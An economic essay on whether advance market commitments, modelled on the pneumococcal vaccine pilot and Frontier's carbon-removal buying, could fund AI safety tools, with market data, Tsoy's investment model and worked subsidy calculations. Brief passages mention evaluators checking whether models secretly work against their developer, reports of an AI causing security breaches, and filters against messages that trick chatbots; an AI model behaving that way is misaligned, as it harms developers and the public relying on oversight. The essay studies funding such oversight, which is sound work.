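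The fund added $3.50 to the base price of each company's early doses, bringing it to $7. At that rate, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million that each company had promised over ten years. After that, the company received at most $3.50 per dose. The poorest countries paid 20 cents of the base price and Gavi paid the rest. Snyder puts Gavi's own spending on the vaccines at $3.3 billion over the programme, more than twice the AMC fund. Donors planning something similar would therefore need to budget for the base price as well as the top-up.

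The contracts obliged the companies to supply up to the amount they had committed, but Gavi didn't have to buy it. Industry representatives told Snyder and colleagues that uncertain demand was one of their chief concerns. In the simulation, a supplier facing equal chances of full demand and no demand committed no doses. UNICEF, which buys on Gavi's behalf, reduced the risk by guaranteeing to buy 20 per cent of the committed supply in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. Guarantees that small were enough to restore the simulated supplier's commitment to the full 200 million doses.

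By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and annual distribution had passed 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. India, which has by far the most children of any eligible country, did not start until 2017, and then in only five states. In 2020, the pilot's last year, Gavi's scheme bought 139 million doses, 14 per cent fewer than the year before, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021). The supply contracts continue until 2029, according to Gavi. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines have reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

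### How much of this the AMC caused

The estimate of 700,000 lives saved measures the vaccine's effect, and some of those children would have received it without an AMC. Snyder thinks the companies would probably have developed the new vaccines anyway, because rich countries were paying $180 for a three-dose course of the old one. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether an AMC can get a new product invented, though it is better evidence on whether one can speed up the supply of a nearly ready product.

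Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each vaccine, the economists divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide and followed the ratio from the year of the vaccine's launch. Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. The rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages. The economists calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised if pneumococcal coverage had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage.

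But this compares just two vaccines, and Snyder and colleagues had noted in 2011 that rotavirus was a poor choice for comparison. A shift in funding priorities and early concerns about the rotavirus vaccine's safety in developing countries may have slowed it down, which would make the AMC look better than it was. The economists who made the comparison had also advised on the pilot's design. They write that "we lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the AMC. Their case for the AMC depends on the pneumococcal vaccine being so cheap, at about $83 for each year of healthy life gained, that even a small chance of having sped it up would justify the money.

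It is also hard to credit the design for faster vaccination because donors and Gavi together spent nearly $5 billion, which would probably have sped up vaccination through ordinary purchasing too. The rotavirus comparison helps somewhat to separate the effect of the design from that of the money, since Snyder says Gavi invested a similar amount in that vaccine.

### Whether the donors overpaid

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected to the price. Its MSF Access Campaign (2020) argued that the designers lacked information about the manufacturers' costs and had too few people with industry experience, and that a price ceiling below $3.50 might have been enough. It added that Pfizer and GSK had cut their prices by only about 15 per cent in a decade, and that countries may struggle to pay even the lower price when they lose Gavi's support.

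Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little is a much worse mistake than paying too much. Suppose a dose is worth $40 to the people it protects, and donors can offer $3.50 or $2. The lower price saves $1.50 a dose. But if it also brings a 5 per cent risk that the company refuses to take part, donors lose on average 5 per cent of the $38 gain ($40 minus $2), or $1.90, so $3.50 is the better offer. In their own calculation, a 4 per cent risk of refusal was enough to justify $3.50, although they say the figure is sensitive to what donors would have done with the savings.

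They also point out that a company's lowest acceptable price can be well above its manufacturing cost. The company has to pay for its factory, and it may fear that richer countries will demand a discount once they see what Gavi pays. At the time, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the American public health agency was paying $137. But both companies carried on when the price fell to $2.90, and the economists concede that at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start.

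The economists' reply justifies a generous price when donors know little about costs, but it doesn't fully answer the charity's complaint that the donors should have known more. The expert group tried to learn more by interviewing people in the industry, consultants and its own specialists, but still couldn't narrow the range of plausible production costs by much. Snyder suggests making several diseases compete for an AMC before choosing one, so that companies that exaggerate their costs risk losing the scheme to another disease.

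The argument for offering a generous price also depends on the product being worth far more than it costs. If the dose in the example were worth $6 instead of $40, the same 5 per cent risk would cost only 20 cents on average, and donors should offer $2. The public value of interpretability tools is still unmeasured, so donors subsidising them couldn't be confident that paying too much was a smaller mistake than paying too little.

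### Carbon removal and the commitments now on offer

The largest current scheme to call itself an AMC buys carbon removal, the permanent storage of carbon dioxide taken out of the air. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers led by the payments company Stripe, started it in 2022, borrowing the idea from the pneumococcal pilot. New funding of $915 million, from buyers including Anthropic, brought the total promised to $1.8 billion (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

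According to Frontier's *Progress*, by October 2026 Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million to remove about 1.84 million tons, an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent of the contracted amount. Deliveries are rising, and more than two-thirds of those tons have arrived since November 2025, but Frontier warns that some of the rest may come late or never. Most of the money goes into offtakes, which are contracts to buy future output at an agreed price. A smaller part pays young companies in advance and so resembles push funding.

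Frontier differs from Kremer and Glennerster's design in several ways. Its members buy the carbon removal outright, so no separate customer makes a co-payment to test demand. It also picks companies and signs a contract with each at a price suited to it, whereas the original design made one offer to anyone who met the specification. Snyder has suggested that a fund like this could instead promise to buy a much larger quantity at $50 a ton ten years from now, which would reward whoever found a very cheap method.

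The forum proposal for AI safety favours pull funding partly because it should need few staff, but picking companies takes work, and Frontier has investigated more than 500 in four years. Frontier's experience with standards is more encouraging. When it began, no outside registry had rules for verifying permanent carbon removal, and registries have since verified deliveries from all the main methods. But they had an obvious unit to count, the ton of carbon dioxide, and safety tools lack one.

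The Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group founded by Kremer, Glennerster and Snyder, designs AMCs and other pull incentives. In an August 2026 blog post for the Center for Global Development, its director listed more that are ready but still need donors. The post addresses people who expect to give away money from the AI boom.

| Target | Size of commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|
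| Universal COVID-19 vaccine | $4.7–6.4 billion | Designed |
| Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs | about $3.5 billion | Designed |
| New uses for generic drugs, common US diseases | about $1 billion per drug and disease | Designed |
| Vaccine to cut methane from livestock | about $700 million | Designed |
| Tests for infection in newborns | $60 million | Raising funds |
| New uses for existing drugs, neglected diseases | $30–50 million per drug and disease | Designed |
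| Sensors for safe drinking water | about $12 million | Raising funds |

The list totals between $10 billion and $12 billion. Nothing on it concerns AI safety, so a donor who wanted an AMC for safety tools couldn't take a finished design from it. The group works mostly on health and climate, so the omission doesn't show that its members considered safety tools and rejected them.

Such a donor would also need somewhere to keep the money. The World Bank held the pneumococcal fund in trust, but many schemes are too small to justify a trust fund or fall outside a development bank's remit. The director therefore proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold donors' money, standardise contracts and arrange independent checks. The lack of such a bank is one reason only a handful of AMCs have followed in the 17 years since the pneumococcal scheme began.

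### What makes a good target

Pull funding suits problems where donors know what they need but not who can best provide it, according to the director of the Market Shaping Accelerator. If donors already know which team should do the work, a grant is simpler.

Suppliers must also be able to respond to the commitment. DFID's *Advance market commitments for low-carbon development*, a 2009 report for the British aid ministry, advises using AMCs where companies can raise capital and expand production fairly easily. GSK was able to open a $411 million vaccine factory in Singapore in 2009, before it had signed a supply contract. A small company making AI safety tools would have more trouble borrowing against a promise of payment in three years.

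There must also be demand for the product, and the companies must believe there will be. Vaccine makers worried about demand even though the disease was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year and Gavi had forecast each country's demand.

Snyder's other condition is that the social need should be great and the commercial reward small. He considers Alzheimer's disease and cancer poor targets for an AMC because, although the need for better treatments is enormous, a company that found one would make a fortune without an AMC. By the same reasoning, an AMC would be wasted on a safety tool that developers already buy at a price that covers its costs.

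## Why some AI safety tools earn less than they are worth

Some safety tools already sell well, so subsidising all of them would waste money. Companies readily buy software that protects their own AI products. Investors are putting large sums into interpretability, although sales figures are hard to find. The case for a subsidy is strongest for evaluations of rare, severe harms, and at least one respected evaluator does some of this work for free.

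### What sells and what doesn't

Security filters have the clearest market. These programs sit between an AI model and its users and block harmful messages, such as one designed to trick a chatbot into revealing customer records. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from 2025, lists eight purchases of AI security start-ups by larger security companies within 18 months. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, and Cisco paid an estimated $500 million for Robust Intelligence. The cheapest, Apex Security, cost about $105 million. The listed prices, several of which are estimates, total about $2.5 billion.

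These prices probably overstate the value of what the start-ups were selling. Forrester describes the buyers as racing to hire experts and afraid of being the only large vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. But Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that surging demand for AI security helped Palo Alto Networks beat expectations in its latest quarter. The company's sales of AI security alone are less clear. Telecompaper's *Palo Alto lifts FY targets as Q3 sales climb 31%* gives annual recurring revenue of $8.1 billion for its newer security products, but these cover far more than AI.

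Companies also want to test their AI products before customers see them. Promptfoo makes a program that runs a list of tests on an AI application and reports where it fails. More than 25 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use its tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI to acquire AI security platform Promptfoo*. That is over 125 companies, some of which may pay nothing because Promptfoo also offers a free version. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo but didn't disclose the price. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives a valuation of about $119 million, while Sacra gives $85.5 million as of July 2025.

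Interpretability is harder to classify. Goodfire, which the forum proposal named as a start-up already working on such tools, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organisation Arc Institute as partners, but gives no revenue or prices. Nine months later, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had looked into buying the company for at least four times that valuation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

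A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so these numbers aren't evidence that interpretability software sells well now, only that a company working on it can raise money without a donor's promise. Goodfire says it used interpretability to halve the rate at which one language model made things up, and to find a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers in a medical model. A business would pay for either result whether or not it made the world safer. A tool for checking whether a model is deceiving its developer might use the same methods but have far fewer customers.

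Evaluations for rare, severe harms have the least visible market. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a November 2026 agreement to let four outside organisations work temporarily inside the company. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developer. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, and Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

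According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will cover the pilot's computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace, but Transluce and its staff won't accept payment. Transluce lists this among the terms readers need to know to judge its independence. Its income from the work is therefore zero, however much the work is worth to OpenAI, so a donor who judged evaluations by their sales would badly underrate this one.

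Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. OpenAI has an obvious reason to pay for help debugging a training run, but less reason to pay for a public report on the weaknesses of its tests, even though the public might value the report more.

### Why large buyers spend so little

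If Anthropic or a company like it declines to buy a safety tool, it has probably decided that the tool isn't worth the price to it, rather than that it can't afford the tool. The poorest countries in the pneumococcal vaccine scheme, by contrast, paid 20 cents a dose because they couldn't afford more. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. The whole $1.5 billion vaccine fund equals about eight days of that revenue. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it had no operating profit to draw on, but a $5 million tool would cost only 0.03 per cent of the quarter's revenue.

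One reason a developer might not buy a safety tool is that most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Suppose a test costs $1 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure. The failure would cost the developer $300 million in lost business and fines, and everyone else $10 billion. On average, the test saves the developer $300,000 and other people $10 million. The developer won't buy it, although it is worth about ten times its price. By contrast, a company that buys a security filter is mostly protecting itself from losing its own data and customers.

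Lawsuits and bad publicity narrow this gap by making the developer bear some of the cost of the harm. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. This suggests that developers are more interested in buying safety tools after an incident has hurt them. But a developer can't lose more than the company is worth, so it bears a smaller share of the cost as the possible harm grows.

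A tool for examining the training of the most advanced models also has very few possible customers. If it costs $5 million to build and only five developers might buy it, each has to pay $1 million, and the toolmaker loses a fifth of its income if one stops buying. A tool with 125 customers could recover the same cost at $40,000 each. When there are so few buyers, each can bargain hard once the tool exists, which is the hold-up problem that vaccine makers faced. A developer can also buy the whole toolmaker, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. Such a sale may be good for the founders and encourage others to build tools, but a rival developer might hesitate to test its unreleased models with software that OpenAI owns.

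Developers can also build the tools themselves. OpenAI already has its own alignment evaluations and monitoring systems, which Transluce and METR have come to examine. A developer's staff can see the whole model, don't need a contract and are less likely to leak secrets. An internal tool may find faults just as well as an outside one, in which case the outside toolmaker's poor sales don't need fixing. But an internal tool can't easily provide results that outsiders have reason to trust. The developer gets only part of the benefit of that trust, so it tends to pay too little for independence.

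Free tools also hold prices down, because few companies will pay much for a test if a decent free one exists. Promptfoo's founders and OpenAI say they will keep developing the free version, and Transluce, a non-profit, also builds open tools. This is good for users, but it means a very widely used tool can earn little while its maker still has to pay staff. Promptfoo's investors hoped it would sell extra features to large companies. That works less well for a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, because few businesses need such a test.

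Restricted access to models can also hold back a toolmaker, even one with a willing funder and a good product. Interpretability software needs to read a model's internal activity, which users of a commercial chatbot never see. Toolmakers can partly get around this by using open models. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and their training data, describes how Goodfire used them in 2026 to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. But a method that works on an open model may not work on a larger, closed one, and the toolmaker can test it there only if the developer grants access.

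The terms of the OpenAI pilot show how narrow this permission can be. Transluce gets six weeks with "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff may read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of past tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves which Transluce staff take part. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control. It will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

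These restrictions make it harder for a toolmaker to show that its product works, which is already difficult. A customer who buys a tool to reduce made-up answers can count them before and after using it. But if a failure affects one model in 1,000 and a tool halves that risk, a developer with one model will most likely see no failure whether or not it uses the tool. The developer can't tell a good tool from a useless one by waiting, so it has little reason to pay extra for the good one.

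The case for a subsidy is also weaker when nobody can show that a tool prevents harm, because its low price may then be correct. The strongest argument for donor money is that a tool can protect people other than its buyer, a real benefit that the buyer's price leaves out. The other causes of low earnings need different remedies, or none. A subsidy won't get a toolmaker access to a secret model, and it shouldn't support an outside tool when developers have built a better one themselves.

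### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. In this setup, one provider trains a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agencies' reputations.

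Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and customer demand sets the prices.

The firms bear the costs of accidents, while the provider isn't liable and its reputation doesn't suffer. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the firms money and they will pay a higher fee for it. The provider's share of the saving depends on its bargaining power. The firms therefore pay for safety directly through their own training and indirectly through the fee.

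Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples. If a firm collects *k* examples and the provider collects *n*, the firm's total is

s = k + n^ρ

where ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples suit the firm's product less well than the firm's own. With ρ at one half, 900 examples from the provider do as much good as 30 from the firm. The firm's cost per unit of output is then

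a + b / s^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how expensive it is to fall short of that, and β sets how fast extra examples help. The firm adds examples until the next one costs more than it saves. This gives a target for the total:

target = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of an example and *A* is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost goes up.

Suppose β is 1 and *Ab*/λ is 10,000, so the target is 100. If the provider has collected 900 examples, worth 30 to the firm, the firm adds 70 of its own. If the provider then increases its collection to 3,600 examples, worth 60, the firm cuts back to 40, and the total is still 100. The provider's extra work saves the firm money but doesn't make the product safer, and this remains true until the provider has collected more than 10,000 examples.

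Competition affects the target through *A*. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are partly just moving from one firm to another. Firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. If *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are, a single firm's incentive exceeds the industry's by a factor of

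(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With four firms and γ = 1/2, the factor is 2. If β = 1, each firm's target is then 41 per cent above the level that maximises industry profit.

That level may not be best for everyone. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which is the firms' profits plus the benefit consumers get from their products. Firms exceed this second level only if γ + γ²(m − 1) is greater than 2. For the four firms, the expression equals 1.25, and their target falls about 6 per cent short. With ten firms it would equal 2.75, and they would overshoot.

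More competition does not always bring more safety. Each additional rival takes sales from the others, so every firm has less to gain from lower costs, and the target falls. Making the products more alike also lowers the target until they are close substitutes, and raises it after that. With four firms, the change comes at a γ of roughly 0.78.

The provider is more likely to invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its safety work and keeps only part of the benefit. If it charges a subscription, has equal bargaining power with the firms, and ρ is one half, it will collect only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are also adding their own. Charging by the amount of text processed makes this worse. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

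In that situation the shortfall makes safety more expensive, because four firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once. Products are no less safe, since each firm makes up the difference. Safety can suffer when the provider does everything and the firms add nothing, which happens if there are enough firms to make the provider's investment worthwhile. Even then, competition counteracts the shortfall by making each firm willing to pay more for safety than is best for the industry. In the four-firm example the two effects cancel exactly if the goal is industry profit, but the provider still invests too little for market welfare.

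By the same logic, the effect of a subsidy depends on who is doing the safety work. While the firms are adding examples, making safety work cheaper for them raises the total. If a modest subsidy goes to the provider at that point, the provider does more, but the firms spend less and the total stays the same. Once the provider is doing all the work, a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

Tsoy's model applies only loosely to the tools that most need a subsidy. It deals with frequent, minor failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its measure of market welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers, though Tsoy considers a version that does in an appendix. It assumes that the firms are identical, that there is only one provider, and that having the language model doesn't let any firm drive the others out of business. One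 could treat a good tool as lowering the price of safety work, but the model has no toolmakers, so it can't explain who would build the tool.

The results come from algebra, not data on real companies, and they depend on the assumptions. Tsoy points out that weak safety regulation could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which had one firm and a different cost formula, but this doesn't happen in Tsoy's. Still, Tsoy's model shows that for ordinary harms, a provider can invest too little in safety even when its customers bear the costs of accidents and want a safer AI model. The shortfall should be larger for severe harms to people who aren't customers, because nobody in the market pays for the damage.

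### Who pays now, and what is in shortest supply

Philanthropy supports much of the work that has no commercial customer. Coefficient Giving assessed more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, which is less than Anthropic's average revenue in a single day. Those grants covered many kinds of research besides tools. Governments also pay for testing through public institutes. The British government started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. Such an institute can build tests for dangers that no company would pay to measure, and its staff don't depend on developers for their salaries.

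Venture capital goes to tools that might find many customers. The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million in a round that included Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), then another $150 million. The $200 million total is of the same order as a year of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants. Promptfoo raised $22 million to $23 million. But investors expect a return and will steer a company towards whatever sells, which for Goodfire includes custom models and drug research as well as safety.

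Developers pay for their own safety teams and cover some of outsiders' costs, but it is hard to say how much they spend. The price of Promptfoo is undisclosed, and Transluce's announcement doesn't give the value of the computing power that OpenAI will supply. Without such figures, a donor can't easily tell whether a subsidy would add to a developer's safety budget or replace part of it.

More money would help some toolmakers much more than others. It would help most where a non-profit could build a narrow evaluation, using open models or ordinary commercial access, if the non-profit could pay two or three more people. It would help least with work like Transluce's at OpenAI, where the evaluator has turned down payment and the developer controls how long the evaluator stays and what it sees.

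Access to the most advanced models depends mainly on what developers choose to allow. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI in September 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of that pledge, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't settled. If access widens, money could soon become the tighter limit.

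Skilled people may also be scarce. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Few people can do such work, and those who can could earn a great deal elsewhere. The security companies on Forrester's list were buying start-ups partly for their PhD-level experts, and Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind. Donors can pay higher salaries, but in the short run this mostly moves experts from one employer to another. Training new experts takes years, and a toolmaker will start training them only if it expects the money to last.

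Lack of access limits evaluations inside the largest developers more than anything else today, so a subsidy would do little unless it gave developers a reason to give evaluators access to their models. Lack of money is more likely to limit narrow tests that toolmakers can build without special permission. Commercial security products have less of both problems, and donors can leave them to the market.

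## What a payment on use would have to be, and who should receive it

The subsidy a narrow safety test would need depends on what the test costs to build, how many developers would use it and what they would pay. Toolmakers rarely publish such figures, so the following example uses invented numbers.

### The smallest payment that would get a tool built

Suppose a test costs $20 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the toolmaker spends $3 million a year maintaining it for three years, and eight developers each pay $0.5 million a year to use it. Each year of use by one developer (a "developer-year") also brings $4 million of outside benefit by reducing the chance of an accident that would hurt other people.

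Eight developers over three years make 24 developer-years, so a working test earns $12 million in sales, of which $9 million goes to maintenance. The toolmaker would have to spend $20 million for an even chance of getting $3 million back, so it doesn't start. Yet the test would be a good investment for society. A success would be worth $108 million to developers and everyone else, or $99 million after maintenance. Halving that for the risk of failure and subtracting the $20 million leaves an average gain of $29.5 million.

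Now suppose donors promise a top-up of *s* million dollars per developer-year. The toolmaker breaks even on average when

0.5 × 24 × (0.5 + *s*) = 20 + 0.5 × 9

which makes *s* about $1.54 million. The donors have to set aside 24 times that, or $37 million. They will spend it only if the test works, so the average cost to them is $18.5 million.

With three users instead of eight, the same costs are spread over only 9 developer-years. The break-even top-up rises to about $4.94 million, more than the $4 million of outside benefit it would buy, so the test is no longer worth building and donors should not fund it.

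In general, let *C* be the development cost, *p* the chance of success, *M* the total cost of maintenance, *U* the number of developer-years and *v* the private value of each. Then

*s* = (*C*/*p* + *M*)/*U* − *v*

A tool is worth building if *s* is no higher than the outside benefit per developer-year. The formula ignores discounting (a dollar in three years is worth less than a dollar today), so a real toolmaker would need somewhat more than *s*.

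| Case | Break-even top-up per developer-year | Fund | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight users | $1.54 million | $37 million | $29.5 million |
| Four users | $3.58 million | $43 million | $2.5 million |
| Three users | $4.94 million | $44.5 million | −$4.25 million |
| Eight users, one-in-four chance of success | $3.21 million | $77 million | $4.75 million |

At the break-even top-up, the toolmaker is equally likely to gain or lose $20 million. Few small companies would take that bet, so donors would probably have to offer more. A top-up of $2 million would cost donors an extra $5.5 million on average. But if the toolmaker refused the lower offer, donors would lose the whole $29.5 million gain, so the higher offer is better if it removes a refusal risk of more than about 19 per cent.

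The toolmaker also has to guess how many developers will sign up, which is a disadvantage of paying on use. If it thinks three and eight developers are equally likely, it needs $2.47 million per developer-year, and the donors have to set aside $59 million in case all eight sign up. A fixed fee would spare the toolmaker the risk of low sign-up, but the donors would pay in full even if only three developers wanted the test.

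Once the test works, its sales of $4 million a year cover its upkeep of $3 million. Donors could then cancel the subsidy and the toolmaker would still keep the test running. A toolmaker that foresees this won't start building the test unless the promise of a subsidy is binding.

### Top-ups, refunds and bargaining

With a top-up, the developer pays the toolmaker $0.5 million a year and the donors pay the other $1.54 million. With a refund, the developer pays the full $2.04 million and claims $1.54 million back.

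In a competitive market, it wouldn't matter whether the donors paid toolmakers a top-up or developers a refund. If many toolmakers sold similar tests, competition would push what each received down to its costs. A toolmaker that kept the top-up without cutting its price would lose customers to one that did cut it. With refunds, toolmakers could charge $2.04 million, because developers would still pay $0.5 million after the refund.

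A narrow test is more likely to have one seller and a few large buyers. Once the test exists, serving another developer costs the toolmaker almost nothing, so the toolmaker and the developer bargain over the full $2.04 million. If they split it equally, the toolmaker gets $1.02 million per developer-year. That comes to $24.5 million after a success, half of what the toolmaker needs, so it doesn't build the test.

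With an equal split, the toolmaker needs a top-up of $3.58 million to break even, and the fund grows from $37 million to $86 million. The developer receives $1.54 million of each top-up, so the toolmaker is in effect paying its customer to use the test. The donors still gain slightly, since the outside benefit is $4 million, but a large part of their money goes to some of the richest companies in the world.

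In this simple model, the split depends on bargaining strength and is the same for a top-up as for a refund. Evidence from car sales suggests that in practice it matters who receives the payment. Busse, Silva-Risso and Zettelmeyer (2006), in *$1,000 Cash Back*, compared American car makers' rebates to customers with their discounts to dealers. Customers ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of a customer rebate but only 30 to 40 per cent of a dealer discount. Wible, summarising the study, stresses how much a slight advantage in information can be worth in a negotiation. Customers who don't know about a dealer discount can't ask for a share of it.

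If safety tools followed the same pattern, a toolmaker would keep 60 to 70 per cent of a top-up and only 10 to 30 per cent of a refund. They probably wouldn't follow it closely, because a donor would announce the subsidy publicly and a developer's lawyers would read the terms. But the car study suggests paying the toolmaker if the aim is to get a tool built.

Donors can prevent most of the bargaining by fixing both the price and the top-up, as the vaccine contracts did. They then have to guess what the test is worth to a developer, and it is better to guess too low than too high. If they set the price at $0.8 million, nobody buys. If they set it at $0.2 million, all eight developers buy, but the fund has to grow to about $44 million.

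### When even a free tool costs too much

Besides paying for a tool, a developer needs engineers to connect it to their systems, security staff to check it, and someone to read the results. Suppose this work costs $0.8 million a year and the tool is worth $0.5 million a year to the developer. The developer would then lose $0.3 million a year by using the tool, even if the tool were free. A top-up to the toolmaker doesn't change that unless the toolmaker passes some of it on to the developer.

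The donors could make the test free and pay each developer $0.3 million to use it. The toolmaker would still need $2.04 million, which would bring the total to $2.34 million per developer-year and the fund to about $56 million. But a developer that pays nothing has less reason to check whether the tool is any good.

A better arrangement, at the same cost, is for the donors to reimburse the $0.8 million of installation work and pay the toolmaker its usual $1.54 million, while the developer still pays $0.5 million for the test. The donors would need to check the installation bills, because developers could inflate them.

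Donors probably can't cover the cost of delay. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a test delayed a model that would have added 1 per cent to that revenue, each day of delay would cost about $1.85 million, more than a year's top-up. A subsidy is therefore more promising for tests that run alongside other work than for those that hold up a release.

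### Paying for use that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the share of subsidised use that would not have happened without the subsidy. In the example so far, it is 100 per cent, because nobody would have built the test without the donors' promise. If four of the eight developers would have bought or built an equally good test anyway, the donors would still pay $37 million after a success, but only 12 of the 24 developer-years of use would be additional. Each additional one would then cost them $3.08 million instead of $1.54 million.

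The donors' cost for each extra developer-year is the top-up divided by the additionality. With a top-up of $1.54 million and an outside benefit of $4 million, the subsidy is worth paying only if additionality is at least about 39 per cent.

The most obvious danger is subsidizing tools that are already on sale. More than 125 of the largest American companies already use Promptfoo's software, so a top-up on it would mostly pay for tests that companies were going to run anyway.

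Donors could pay only for use above a developer's previous level. This would help with an existing tool but not with a new one, because every developer's use of a new tool starts at zero. A developer that replaced its own test with the subsidised one would look like a new user, even though its models were no safer. Donors would have to ask what testing each developer did before, and developers would have a reason to understate it.

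### What replaces the price cap and the factory

The vaccine contracts capped the price after the subsidy ran out and required each company to commit factory capacity. A safety tool instead needs support staff, computing power and repeated work to keep up with new models.

A price cap near the cost of making another copy would be almost zero and leave the toolmaker unable to pay for maintenance, so the cap has to be high enough to cover upkeep. If upkeep is $3 million a year and eight developers share it, each would owe $375,000 a year, which they would pay. With five developers, each would owe $600,000, more than the test is worth to them, so the toolmaker would abandon the test when the subsidy ended. Donors could guard against this by setting aside money for upkeep, or by requiring the toolmaker to hand over the code if it stops maintaining the test.

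Support staff are the closest thing a toolmaker has to factory capacity. If one engineer can support two developers, a toolmaker with two engineers can serve only four of the eight developers. If the fund stays open until it is empty, the toolmaker can keep a small staff and collect all the money slowly, much as a vaccine maker could with a small factory. A closing date removes most of the incentive to do this. In the example, a toolmaker that served four developers for three years would collect half the fund and lose the rest. Donors could also reserve money according to how many developers the toolmaker commits to support.

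The contract needs a separate clause requiring the toolmaker to keep its tool up to date for new models. A developer might be willing to keep using an old test that its latest model passes easily, so its willingness to pay doesn't show that the test still works. When a major new model comes out, donors could suspend the top-up until the toolmaker has adapted the test to it.

Unlike the code, computing power has to be paid for on every run. If the test used $1 million of computing per developer-year, the break-even subsidy would rise by the same amount, to $2.54 million. The developer will usually bear this cost, since it is unlikely to let its secret models run on anyone else's machines. It therefore makes sense to refund the developer. But OpenAI agreed to cover the computing costs of Transluce's pilot without a refund, so donors shouldn't assume that developers need one.

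### Subsidies for safety and subsidies for computing

A developer that saves money on safety tools can spend the savings on making its models more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model of an AI race to study whether this leaves the world safer. In the model, each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to its rivals raises a company's chance of winning, while safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them.

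If a company puts *x* units of computing into performance and *y* into safety, it achieves

performance: *P* = *B* × *x*^β

safety: *S* = *A* × *y*^α / *P*^θ

*S* is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster, so an *S* of 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* set how productive the company is at each kind of work, and α and β set how quickly the results grow with more computing. The important number is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

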